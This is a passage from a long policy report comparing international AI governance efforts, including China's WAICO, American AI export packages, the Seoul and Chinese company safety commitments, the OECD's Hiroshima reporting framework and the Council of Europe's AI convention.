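Xi made his offers in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), his speech on the day after the signing. The 5,000 training places over five years work out to seven or eight a year for each of some 130 developing countries. A place can mean a seminar, which could last a few days. Eight well-trained officials could make a difference in a small ministry, but they are far too few to close a skills gap between countries.

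At least two of the six regional groups to which he promised cooperation centres already had one. China and the ASEAN countries had set up a joint centre for applying AI in 2025, according to MP-IDSA's *China’s AI Diplomacy and the Global South*, and a BRICS centre had existed in Shanghai since January 2025, according to Basu's *China’s Pivot on Global AI* (2026). Veronika Blablová, writing for CEIAS, sees WAICO mostly as an umbrella organisation for AI projects that China was already running with individual countries.

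The World Internet Conference (2026) reports that China has held several workshops on AI development, governance and use, and launched more in 2026. The organisation is based in China, so its report is not an independent account of Chinese aid. The number of people trained, by country and length of course, would be better evidence than the number of workshops.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the part of China's offer that it has clearly delivered. Users had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times by August 2026, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). On OpenRouter, a marketplace popular with software developers, Chinese models processed 25 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that AI models read and write) in the last week of June, 78% more than American models, India's World reports. That figure excludes customers who buy directly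 from companies such as OpenAI. Neither figure measures how many users live in developing countries.

A free model can still be expensive to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released just before the Shanghai conference, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up about 1.4 terabytes, so running it requires a cluster of specialised chips that poorer countries lack. They can use smaller models or rent computing power, but both options still cost money.

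It is also uncertain how long foreigners will be able to download Chinese models. Chatham House cites reports that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether that access should continue. Chinese laboratory leaders said they had felt no pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Beijing and the companies make these decisions, and WAICO's members have no right to be consulted.

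The American offer is more commercial. *The Other AI Race* (Lu and Winter-Levy, 2025) had called for a strategy to promote exports of American AI to the Global South. In New Delhi, the Trump administration presented the American AI Exports Program, which combines American chips, cloud services and models into packages for foreign buyers. One part would include partner countries' own leading AI firms in these packages. A new Tech Corps, within the Peace Corps, would send people to help with deployment, and four federal agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, would help with finance. Kratsios told governments that American companies would build the infrastructure, and said "it's yours".

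Brookings described these measures as new initiatives in March, so there was little delivery to measure then. The offer lost some of its appeal in June, when the US Commerce Department briefly restricted foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most capable models. This showed that buyers could lose access to a model even if they owned the data centre. Semafor reported that the controls had caused massive disruption for foreign companies and governments that used the models. Washington lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards.

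European and British help is older but harder to separate from ordinary development aid. At the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain announced an £80 million programme on AI for development with Canada, the Gates Foundation and others, mostly for Africa. In February 2025 Britain decided to cut its total aid budget from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027, which makes any expansion unlikely. The EU's Global Gateway set out to mobilise up to €300 billion by 2027, but that includes railways, energy and health, and much of it is loans and private investment, so the total does not show how much Europe spends on AI in poorer countries.

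### Does China speak for developing countries?

Xi called WAICO a major move "to answer the call of the Global South". The case for this claim is stronger than many Western critics acknowledge. The BRICS and New Delhi texts show that developing countries want access, skills and respect for their sovereignty, and China put these at the centre of its proposals while Britain and South Korea were running summits mainly about safety. China has also shared some of the leadership by co-chairing, with Zambia, a group of about eighty countries and UN bodies on AI capacity building.

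However, sharing developing countries' views does not make China their representative. No developing country asked China to negotiate on its behalf, and those that joined WAICO seem to have signed a text that China wrote. India, the most populous developing country, stayed out and sent only a mid-ranking delegation to the Shanghai conference. Chinese officials could answer that someone has to start a new organisation, and that members can now vote to change its course. That answer is reasonable for the first year, but it will become less convincing if the Council keeps approving only Chinese proposals.

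Critics argue that China is really seeking votes and customers. Basu expects it to use WAICO to form a common position on AI governance, then take that position to the UN to seek support for rules that give the state more control. Blablová thinks the organisation may give China a "standing constituency" at the UN and open channels for Chinese AI. A US State Department spokesperson told Semafor that such partnerships lead to "dependency on Chinese infrastructure" and poor technical standards.

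The charge about votes is plausible, but it describes normal diplomacy. EU members also coordinate their positions at the UN, and 38 countries fall far short of a majority of the UN's 193 members. The charge would be more serious if China made its help conditional on votes, but Xi's offers carry no public condition that countries join WAICO or support China at the UN.

The evidence also supports the charge about customers, which applies to Washington as well. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said in New Delhi that "we want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack". Suppliers with selfish motives can still sell useful products. Alicia García Herrero, another of the CEIAS experts, says that Chinese developers make almost no visible profit from models that anyone can copy. If so, China gains less from selling models than from having other countries build on them, and dependence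 is the more serious worry. Basu gives the example of a Chinese model that censors material on the right to protest wherever people use it. Samm Sacks, an analyst cited by Semafor, counters that some of these models answer more freely abroad and that users can change the restrictions. Changing them takes good engineers, however, and many of the countries China wants to help have few.

Governments have so far complied less than the critics fear. At a UN conference in Geneva in July 2026, Chinese officials and executives pitched open-source AI to ministers from Pakistan, Zambia and elsewhere. Chinese firms supplied Tanzania's national fibre network with Chinese state loans, yet the head of the country's technology commission told Semafor that he was developing a national AI model on which start-ups could use either Chinese or American technology. Cameroon was testing a small model for civil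 servants on an IBM mainframe. Both countries are founding members of WAICO. So are Indonesia and Malaysia, which have bought Chinese digital infrastructure but draw on EU and UN norms for their own rules, according to a report that MP-IDSA cites.

These countries are choosing their own suppliers and laws, which gives them some independence but no say over what a forum discusses. A better test of their influence over the agenda would be a proposal in WAICO's Council that many members want and China doesn't. Payment for training data is an obvious candidate, since Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Ethiopia have already asked for it in Rio.

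## Who sits at the table besides governments

Only governments sit on WAICO's Council, so authors, musicians and newspapers, who would gain the most from payment for training data, can't propose it there. The companies that would have to pay have no seat either. Both groups take part in other AI forums, though what they can do there varies widely.

In a multistakeholder forum, companies, researchers or civil society (such as campaign groups, charities and trade unions) can change the text that governments are discussing, while in a state-centric forum they can only comment on it, if they are present at all. For example, a trade union that wants a declaration to cover workers dismissed by an algorithm can change the text if it sits in the drafting group and its sentence stays in unless somebody objects, but it can only comment if it has to email a ministry that is free to ignore the message.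 Chinese officials usually call the state-centric model "multilateral". Both that term and "multistakeholder" come from earlier disputes over who should run the internet.

This test leaves out lobbying. A company without a seat may still get its way by persuading its own government beforehand, and large companies are better placed to do this than charities.

| Forum | Participants besides governments | What they can do to the text |
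|---|---|---|
| OECD | Advisory bodies and an expert group | Help draft it; governments adopt it |
| GPAI before its merger | Expert groups | Write reports, but not governments' decisions |
| AI summit series | Invited companies, researchers and civil society | Comment on declarations; companies sign separate commitments |
| Hiroshima Process | Partners' Community | Comment on texts the G7 has already adopted |
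| WAIC | Exhibitors, scholars and speakers | Comment |
| WAICO | None by right | Nothing, unless the Council lets them in |

### Drafting at the OECD and GPAI

The OECD has standing advisory bodies for business, trade unions, civil society and internet engineers. They send delegates to its committee on digital policy and comment on drafts while governments are still negotiating. For the AI Principles, the OECD also set up an expert group. Natorski reports that its members came from governments and, to some extent, from industry, unions, campaign groups and universities. The group wrote the starting text for the negotiations, and committees of government officials then reworked and adopted it.

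The experts were not entirely free to decide the text. South Korea chaired both the expert group and the committee, and a government representative told Natorski that the chairman had steered the debate towards a text the United States could accept. Still, a union official in the expert group wrote a sentence that was kept in an international recommendation. Nothing in the public record suggests that outsiders had as much influence over a summit declaration or a Chinese-led text.

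GPAI gave its experts more freedom, but over less important texts. They chose projects and wrote reports on subjects such as data governance and the future of work, but the reports committed nobody to anything. Governments controlled the partnership itself, including the decision to merge it with the OECD's work. According to Natorski, the partnership had suffered from French and Canadian dominance, an uncertain budget and an unclear mandate.

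### Guests at the summits

Britain invited companies such as OpenAI and research groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute to the Bletchley summit, but only governments signed the declaration. Just before it opened, more than a hundred unions, rights groups and individual experts complained in an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that the summit had marginalised the people AI affected most. They also objected to its focus on distant risks. The two complaints were connected, since a union taking part would probably have raised more immediate concerns such as jobs.

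The companies got closer to the decisions than the unions did. They joined the smaller second-day meeting on testing new models. But even companies could not sign or amend the main declarations. The Seoul Declaration, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), is in the name of "world leaders" alone.

The G7's Hiroshima Process has a Partners' Community for participants other than states. Natorski names Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Japanese company Rakuten among its members, along with the World Bank and two civil-society groups, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and SaferAI. The G7 had finished its texts before the community existed, as with the Friends Group for countries. Members can support the texts and discuss how to apply them, so on this test they are commentators.

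Western governments sometimes exclude outsiders from negotiations. Companies and civil society helped prepare the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but states negotiated the most sensitive parts behind closed doors. Natorski writes that the United States had asked for this because it did not want its positions made public. Several civil-society organisations, including the digital rights group Access Now, were also disappointed that the American resolution adopted by the UN General Assembly in March 2024 did not, in their view, reflect "a true multistakeholder model".

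That resolution still gave groups outside government a larger role than the Chinese one that followed in July. The American text invites them to contribute to regulation and governance. Their role in the Chinese text, in Natorski's summary, is mainly to support a state-led effort with technology and money.

### The crowd at WAIC and the empty seats at WAICO

Judged by attendance alone, Shanghai would have the most open forum. The 2026 World AI Conference drew more than 1,100 companies and 1,568 experts, 432 of them foreign speakers, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Eleven attendees had won a Turing Award, a Nobel Prize or a Fields Medal. The conference included nearly 160 forums, and investors signed on to 32 local AI projects worth more than 40.9 billion yuan, about $6 billion.

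Governments signed the WAICO agreement the day before the conference opened, so none of these visitors could have influenced it there. Visitors to the previous year's conference could not have influenced the Action Plan there either, because China released it on the first day. But Chinese scholars and companies may well have advised on both texts in private.

WAICO is more closed than WAIC. Only states can be members, and universities, companies and human rights groups cannot even be observers, according to SESEC's account of the agreement, although the Council may accept their money. According to Magliveras, WAICO may also earn revenue from "cooperative projects", which he takes to mean it could sell services.

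Companies will therefore probably enter WAICO as suppliers and donors. Cao and Sun reported that Guo Jiakun, the Chinese spokesperson, said in November that WAICO's work would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, and somebody has to provide the models and data centres for that. The Council can also create working groups and could invite researchers or civil society to join them, though it hasn't yet had the chance to do so.

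China's statements of principle are more open to non-governmental participants than WAICO's rules are. The 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative welcomes companies, research institutes, civil organisations and individuals who want to help govern AI, so Natorski goes too far in reading it as reserving international cooperation on AI for countries. But the Initiative gives these groups no procedure for taking part, and it addresses most of its demands to states. Its opening, as given in the Chinese government's *Contribution by China* (2025), describes AI governance as a common task for all the world's countries. China submitted the Initiative again to a UN commission on science and technology in November 2025.

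### What companies promised in Seoul

Companies themselves became signatories at the Seoul summit in May 2024, when sixteen of them agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. Most of the leading American developers signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. So did Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to sign. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that other Chinese companies had received invitations before the summit.

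The signatories promised to assess the risks of their models at every stage, from development to use. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, each company would set thresholds for the most severe risks, explain how it would keep its models below them, and invest in better tests. Each would also publish a safety framework describing all this. In extreme cases, the UK government announced, a company that could not reduce the risks enough would not develop or release the model at all.

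A company might decide, for example, that none of its models may give a novice substantial help in making a nerve agent. Before releasing a model, the company would test whether it could give such help. If it could, and no safeguard reliably prevented it, the company would have to hold the model back. But the company also decides what counts as substantial help, runs the tests and judges the safeguards.

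Governments had meant to limit companies' discretion to set their own risk thresholds. In the Seoul ministerial statement, they agreed to work towards shared thresholds before the Paris summit. China did not sign it, the law firm Freshfields noted. The Paris statement contained no thresholds, so the only ones under the Seoul commitments were still those the companies set themselves.

The Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI and the American companies Nvidia and Magic joined later. When the British government added their names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, MLex (2025) reported a significant increase in Chinese participation.

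### The promise by seventeen Chinese companies

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺). An industry alliance organised them under the guidance of China's industry ministry. Zhipu signed both these and the Seoul commitments.

Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, compared the Chinese commitments with the Seoul commitments and found some identical language. Both sets of signatories promised to look for severe threats by red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, to be open about what their models can and cannot do, and to create internal structures responsible for safety. He concluded that the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese ones. He saw this as a familiar pattern in which China launches its own version of an idea before joining the international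 one.

The differences Singer found are at least as important. The Chinese document has more on protecting data and critical infrastructure, and includes a line on safety measures for open-source projects. But unlike the Seoul commitments, it does not centre on red lines and what a company will do if a model crosses one. Singer suggests red lines may have looked too restrictive while Beijing was trying to show it would not overregulate AI.

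His title is therefore only partly right about the companies converging. They converged on how to look for danger, but the Chinese companies did not promise to stop if they found it.

The Chinese promise may carry more weight in one respect. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the same alliance made recommendations and drew up an industry pledge, which Singer says later formed the basis for Chinese regulation of recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. This also shows how Chinese companies, unlike campaign groups critical of the state, can influence a text without a seat in any international forum. They help write the rules at home, under a ministry's supervision, and their government presents its position abroad.

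The companies renewed the commitments at the 2025 World AI Conference, this time under China's AI safety association. The new version put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and preventing frontier risks, according to AI Frontiers. DeepSeek, the best-known original signatory, was not among the companies that renewed the commitments.

### Who kept the promises

The Seoul signatories were supposed to share their safety frameworks before the Paris summit. A week after the summit, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the promise.

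The research group METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, uses a more lenient measure, counting only whether a company has published a framework. Twelve of the twenty signatories have done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six have not: Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Mistral, the American company Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The other two are borderline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and that Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

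| Home of signatory | Signatories | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|
| China | 3 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | 17 | 12 |

Three companies are too few to conclude much about China. Mistral's absence also shows that a Western government's participation does not guarantee compliance, since France hosted the summit by which the frameworks were due. But the gap matches what AI Frontiers found in 2025, and there is no sign in METR's lists that it has closed. No outside group seems to track the separate Chinese commitments in the same way, so it is hard to say whether those seventeen companies have kept them.

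A published framework is also weak evidence of safe conduct. A company can write a vague one, revise it when a threshold becomes inconvenient, or follow it badly. METR stresses that listing a document does not mean endorsing it. Stronger evidence would be a company holding back a model because it had crossed a threshold, and publishing the test results.

By 2026 some governments no longer relied on voluntary commitments. In January California began requiring the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and from August the EU could fine developers. Compliance is therefore partly a legal requirement for the leading American developers. The September accord with Trump is voluntary, like the Seoul commitments, but it adds outside audits. For Zhipu and MiniMax the Seoul commitments are still voluntary, and the Chinese regulator's compulsory tests mainly cover content.

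### Do governments still decide?

Natorski argues that states keep the decisive role even in forums that call themselves multistakeholder. He borrows from political science the idea of a "shadow of hierarchy", in which outsiders may debate freely and even draft text, but everyone knows that governments can overrule them. He divides the process into three stages and finds governments in charge of each. They set the agenda, negotiate the commitment, and are responsible for carrying it out.

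His evidence on the negotiations is good. When UNESCO wrote its recommendation on AI ethics, an expert group prepared the first draft and governments then negotiated alone. For the UN's Global Digital Compact, the organisers held eight thematic consultations with industry and other experts, but once governments began negotiating the text, these outsiders were limited to updates and exchanges of views. The closed talks at the Council of Europe followed the same pattern, as does every summit declaration.

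He is mostly right about the agenda too. Japan, Italy and Canada each put AI on the G7's agenda when they chaired it, and Britain chose the subject of the Bletchley summit. But companies influenced those choices through what they built. Without ChatGPT, Britain probably would not have called a summit on advanced models in 2023.

The argument is weakest on how commitments are carried out. Natorski treats the AI Business Pledge, another company document from Seoul, as clearly separate from what governments agreed. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are harder to set aside in this way because only the companies could carry them out. Only Mistral could write its framework, for example, although a minister could ask for it.

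Governments can take that power back, as the EU and California have begun to do, and Natorski could call this the shadow of hierarchy at work. In that form, the argument is very hard to disprove, because any government could in principle overrule any company within its borders, so whatever a company decides would count as something the state had allowed. Asking who decided the contested points in practice is more useful. In Seoul, companies decided where to put the thresholds, and at the OECD, experts chose much of the starting text. Natorski wants more research on how companies and experts influence what governments want.

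He is right that the Western-led track is less multistakeholder than its reputation suggests, because outsiders rarely draft its texts. It still differs from WAICO, though by less than the two labels imply. A union can help write the first draft at the OECD and can at least attend a summit.

### Protection from companies and from governments

Many developing countries have a good reason to want governments in control. A small country's ministry may have two or three people who understand AI, while a large AI company has hundreds, as well as lawyers. If every participant may speak and propose text, companies that can afford to attend every meeting will have more influence than most governments. In a body of states, Togo has the same vote as China. During the talks on the Global Digital Compact, the Group of 77 (the main UN bloc of developing countries) and China therefore insisted on a state-led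 process in which all states participated equally.

António Guterres said in Shanghai that AI cannot be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua. Chinese officials can fairly cite his warning about companies, but his warning about countries applies to any organisation that one country designed and hosts.

State control protects people from foreign companies only if their own government uses it for that purpose. A ministry may want to buy what a company wants to sell, such as software that reads citizens' messages, and those citizens take no part in the negotiation. WAICO's planned platform for matching suppliers with buyers could lead to many such negotiations.

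Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends free expression, warns in his contribution to CEIAS that WAICO can matter without replacing other forums. He argues that it can train officials, coordinate research and set technical standards until a state-controlled approach to information seems normal, and that its members can then promote that approach in more influential forums. He adds that China supports the more state-centric parts of the UN's digital work over the Internet Governance Forum, where companies and civil society have a larger role.

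Caster is making a prediction, and he judges that China's bid for leadership is still more aspiration than impact. But the mechanism is plausible. For example, if a journalists' union joined a working group drafting guidance on how chatbots should handle "harmful content", it would immediately ask whether the term covers a report on a minister's corruption. If only ministries and their suppliers took part, nobody present would have a reason to ask.

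Admitting non-government participants does not remove the problem of company power, and can make it worse. "Stakeholders" include both Microsoft and the small groups that try to hold it to account, and Microsoft can send more people. Groups from poorer countries often can't afford to attend. But there is also a practical reason to involve companies: as Magliveras points out, AI is developed mostly by private companies rather than states, so governments that write rules without them may require tests that nobody knows how to run.

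There is a strong case for state control to keep foreign companies from helping to write the rules they will have to follow. The case is much weaker for excluding a journalists' union or a university, which has no model to sell. Governments could keep all the votes and still let such groups read drafts and object to them.

Another intergovernmental organisation in China, the International Mangrove Center in Shenzhen, already admits outside observers. The centre, which works to protect coastal forests, had invited 40 organisations to become observers by July 2026. Thirteen accepted, and the centre admitted them after no member state objected within a month (International Mangrove Center, 2026). One is the China Wetlands Association. Such associations usually work under state supervision in China, so observer seats alone would not bring independent critics into WAICO. Mangroves are also a far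 less sensitive subject than control of information. Still, WAICO's founders chose a less open model than one already available in the same country.

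## Legal form and strength of institutions

WAICO's founders used a treaty to set its rules on participation, whereas the AI summits have no treaty. An organisation with a treaty is not necessarily stronger than a series of meetings without one, because governments can sign a treaty that requires very little of them. They can also accept a voluntary text and let a permanent staff publish how well they are following it.

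### Obligation, precision and delegation

Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane, Andrew Moravcsik, Anne-Marie Slaughter and Duncan Snidal, a group of American political scientists and lawyers, proposed a way to compare such arrangements in *The Concept of Legalization* (2000). They measure how closely an international arrangement resembles law:

- Obligation is how firmly a rule binds those who accepted it.
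- Precision is how clearly the rule defines what they must, may or must not do.
- Delegation is how much authority they have given to someone else, such as a court or a secretariat, to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes or add further rules.

An arrangement can rank high on obligation, precision or delegation and low on the other two. A law that tells motorists to drive carefully is binding but vague, while a sign that recommends 30 kilometres an hour is precise but not binding. Delegation means that someone other than the motorists, such as a judge, decides who broke the rule. Among the scholars' examples, the G7 ranks low on all three measures. An older Council of Europe convention, on national minorities, ranks high on obligation and low on the other two.

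These measures concern rules, but an organisation can be strong even if its rules are not binding. Its strength depends on staff, regular income, good information and a routine that survives a change of government. The table therefore has an extra column for the organisation behind each text. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
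| Summit declarations | None: political statements | Low: broad aims, hardly any deadlines | None: nobody may judge a signatory | Weak: each host brings its own team |
| OECD Recommendation | Low: adherents should follow it but break no law if they don't | Low to medium: defines an AI system but leaves the measures to governments | Low: OECD staff track progress but can't rule on a breach | Strong: permanent staff, income and data |
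| Hiroshima code and reporting framework | None: companies volunteer | Medium: eleven actions and a detailed questionnaire | Low: the OECD publishes reports without checking them | Medium: the G7 relies on OECD staff |
| Council of Europe convention | High on paper, but not yet in force | Medium: concrete duties on complaints, looser ones elsewhere | Low: the parties' conference can only recommend | Medium: existing staff, but no conference before entry into force |
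| WAICO agreement | High for the duties of membership once in force; apparently none on AI itself | Medium: clear voting rules, broad aims | Low: the Council consists of the members | Unproven: a seat and a host, but no known operations |

No instrument rates above "low" on delegation. Governments in both tracks have written principles, and some have signed treaties, but none has let an outside body decide whether it is meeting its AI commitments.

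### Summit declarations and the OECD Recommendation

Summit declarations are not legally binding, and nobody is responsible for monitoring what governments do afterwards. The Bletchley signatories supported a scientific report on AI risks, which independent experts have since updated. Governments have thus delegated the assessment of evidence, but the experts have no mandate to check whether governments kept their promises.

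The OECD Recommendation isn't binding either, though OECD governments expect adherents to do their best to follow it. It differs from the declarations mainly in the work that followed its adoption. OECD staff maintain a database of national AI policies and a monitor of AI incidents. They also publish an index of countries' progress in carrying out the Recommendation and a toolkit that helps officials find gaps in their policies.

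The OECD's usual method is peer review, in which officials from several member countries examine another member's policies, question its government and publish advice. It relies on comparison and embarrassment. For AI, the OECD has used a looser version, carried out largely by its own analysts, who published reviews of Germany and Egypt in 2024. A government that does badly in such a review or in the index loses only some standing. But a minister can look up what other countries require of hospitals that use AI, and an opposition politician can use the same data to ask why her own country requires less.

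### How companies report under the Hiroshima Process

The G7 has no staff, so it needed another organisation to follow up on its 2023 code of conduct for developers. After a ministers' meeting in Trento in March 2024, it asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how companies were applying the code, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft of the reporting framework. The OECD opened it to everyone on 7 February 2025 and set 15 April as the date for the first round of reports.

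A company that takes part fills in a questionnaire on the OECD's website. The first version had seven parts, covering, among other things, how the company identifies risks, protects its models from theft and labels AI-generated content, and what safety research it pays for. The OECD publishes the full answers under the company's name and invites it to update them every year. Companies can report at any time, but the OECD's analysts set cut-off dates for their reviews. Reports that arrived by 1 September 2026 would go into the next one, according to the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page.

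The OECD does not review or verify companies' answers before publishing them, and the companies alone are responsible for what they write. Participants are listed on the OECD's site under the Hiroshima Process's name, but, as CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* points out, the listing is not an endorsement or a certificate. A company that claims to test every model for biological risks will therefore get the same listing whether or not it runs the tests.

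Public answers still have some value because customers, journalists and former employees can compare them with what they know, and a false statement can be used against the company in a lawsuit. A company's private promise to a minister has neither of these checks.

Participation in the first round was modest. Ten large companies had promised to report, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Japanese firms NTT and SoftBank. The OECD's paper on the round, by Perset and Fialho Esposito, was based on reports from 20 organisations. By late 2025 the number had reached 24, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a research group at a Mexican university. Most of these reports described risk management in general terms and contained few figures, and they did not all address the same topics. This is a serious weakness, because the framework is supposed to let outsiders compare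 companies. A customer would struggle to compare an AI supplier that describes its committees with one that describes its tests.

On 28 May 2026 the OECD released version 2.0 during a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. It is shorter and easier to fill in, and the OECD (2026) hopes it will attract small and medium-sized firms in particular. The OECD also matched the questions to several other risk-management systems so that companies can reuse their answers.

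The new version may raise the number of reports without revealing much more about the most capable models. A firm with thirty employees that builds a product on another company's model can explain how it protects customers' data, but it usually can't explain how anyone tested whether the model would help with weapons. A better measure of progress would be how many frontier developers report and how many of them give test results.

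The OECD is publishing its analysis of the 2.0 reports in instalments. *Inside AI risk management* opened the series. *Governing agentic AI* followed, and describes how organisations control AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Covering agents is useful because a company that lets an agent send emails or make payments faces risks that it would not face with a chatbot. But the analysts still rely on companies' own accounts, so they can learn which safeguards companies commonly report and cannot tell which ones work.

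The framework also has to fit with the EU's AI Act, which covers some of the same companies. In *Bridging frameworks*, the OECD describes the voluntary reports and the EU's rules as complementary, but reporting to the OECD does not count as complying with the Act. A developer that gives the OECD a vague answer keeps its listing, whereas one that withholds required information from the European Commission risks a fine.

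### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. The convention is the only text in the table with rules on AI that would be binding in international law.

Many of its articles require each party to "adopt or maintain measures" towards a goal, such as privacy or equality, but let the party choose the measures. The articles on remedies are more precise. For example, if a city stops a woman's housing benefit on the advice of an AI system that can significantly affect human rights, her government must ensure that the system's use is documented, that she can get enough information to contest the decision, and that she can complain to an authority. The government must also assess the risks of such systems, consider whether to ban some uses, and put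 an independent body in charge of oversight.

Her position is less certain if a private bank makes the decision. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies working for them. For all other companies, each party must address the risks but may choose how. Three parties or signatories have declared their choice so far, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies directly, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures".

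The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to AI that protects their national security, although they must still respect international law and their own democratic institutions. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention therefore adds little on frontier safety, where many of the worries are about military uses and unreleased models.

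The parties will supervise one another. Each must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and regularly after that, and the conference can recommend how to interpret the text. Governments that disagree must negotiate or find another peaceful solution. The convention gives no role to the European Court of Human Rights, which belongs to the same organisation. Like the older convention on minorities, the new one imposes duties on governments, but no outside judge decides whether they have met them.

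The convention does not apply yet. Signing a treaty shows that a government means to join, but in most cases the government is bound only after ratifying, usually with its parliament's approval. By 23 October 2026, twenty countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada, had signed the convention, as had the EU. Only the EU had ratified it, at a ministers' meeting in Chișinău on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026).

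The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the organisation's member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member. No EU country has signed separately, so unless one does, the three will have to come from non-EU members such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and Britain. Three months must pass after the fifth ratification, and the convention then enters into force on the first day of the following month. Even if four more signatories had ratified on 24 October, it could not have bound anyone before 1 February 2027.

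### From Li Qiang's proposal to China's ratification

Li Qiang proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed its founding agreement for China on 16 July 2026. The Council of Europe's committee on AI began work on its convention in 2022 and finished in 2024. An agreement that sets up an organisation without requiring members to change their laws would normally take less time to negotiate.

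According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the agreement makes WAICO an "independent intergovernmental international organization". Such a body can usually employ staff, rent offices and sign contracts in its own name, none of which the summit series can do. The ministry says WAICO's aims are international cooperation, global governance and the development of AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". These aims are too broad for anyone to show that a member had acted against them.

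A few days after the signing, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV (2026) reported in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* that the agreement covers WAICO's purposes, basic principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership. Those are the normal contents of a founding charter. The list includes nothing like the Council of Europe's duties to hear complaints or assess risks.

CCTV also reported, citing unnamed sources, that membership would not affect a country's cooperation with others or place "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for constraints that members may later consider necessary. For now, though, the message to hesitant governments is that they can join without changing their laws.

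CCTV's list of priorities, which starts with training and access to technology, is consistent with this. WAICO might come closest to making rules by harmonising technical standards, a function that RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) mentions. RCC is a regional communications body whose members include Russia and several Central Asian states. A technical standard is voluntary at first, but it binds suppliers once governments write it into purchasing contracts. If all WAICO members required the same format for testing medical AI, an outside company would have to use it to sell in those countries.

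China was the first founder to ratify the agreement, on 6 November 2026, 113 days after signing it. The EU took twenty months to ratify the Council of Europe's convention. The difference is unsurprising, since WAICO is China's own project and the Chinese legislature very rarely opposes the leadership. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that lawmakers also adopted laws on cross-border corruption and the Antarctic the day they ratified the agreement.

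*人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Communist Party newspaper *Guangming Daily*, presents the quick ratification as proof that China did not create WAICO for show. This is partly right, because a government that only wanted a ceremony could have stopped in July, and ratification commits China more firmly than a speech would. But it is weak evidence of what WAICO will achieve, because ratifying is easy for China if the agreement doesn't restrict its AI policy.

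### What is still unknown about WAICO

The official announcements do not give the number of ratifications WAICO's agreement needs to enter into force. The National People's Congress Standing Committee (2026) published its decision as a single sentence, without attaching the agreement. The foreign ministry's briefing three days later, which Cao and Sun covered, gave no deadline for the other founders to ratify. The agreement is almost certainly not in force, because only one ratification is known and an organisation can hardly begin with a single member.

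The text is not secret, since Magliveras was able to analyse it. The contribution scale he describes determines only how members will divide the costs. Calculating what Togo will pay also requires the size of the budget, which the July and November announcements do not give. They also do not give the number of staff or a date for the first session of the Council.

These gaps are normal in a young organisation, but they affect how much the 38 founding members can do. Until they ratify the agreement, most are only signatories, and "founding member" is a political title. If the agreement can enter into force after only a few ratifications, a small group of governments might approve the first budget and choose the first officials, and China would have more weight in that group than among all 38. Requiring more ratifications would avoid this but delay the organisation's start.

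### A binding charter and a voluntary text compared

WAICO's agreement places legal duties on its members, while the OECD Recommendation is voluntary but opens governments' policies to public comparison. A government that wanted to buy face-recognition cameras for its police would, as a WAICO member, owe the organisation a yearly contribution and have to accept the results of votes on the organisation's business. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that it would have to meet any standard when buying the cameras. If it adhered to the OECD Recommendation instead, it would have no legal duty, but it would probably face more trouble, because analysts in Paris could record the policy, compare it with those of other countries and publish the comparison.

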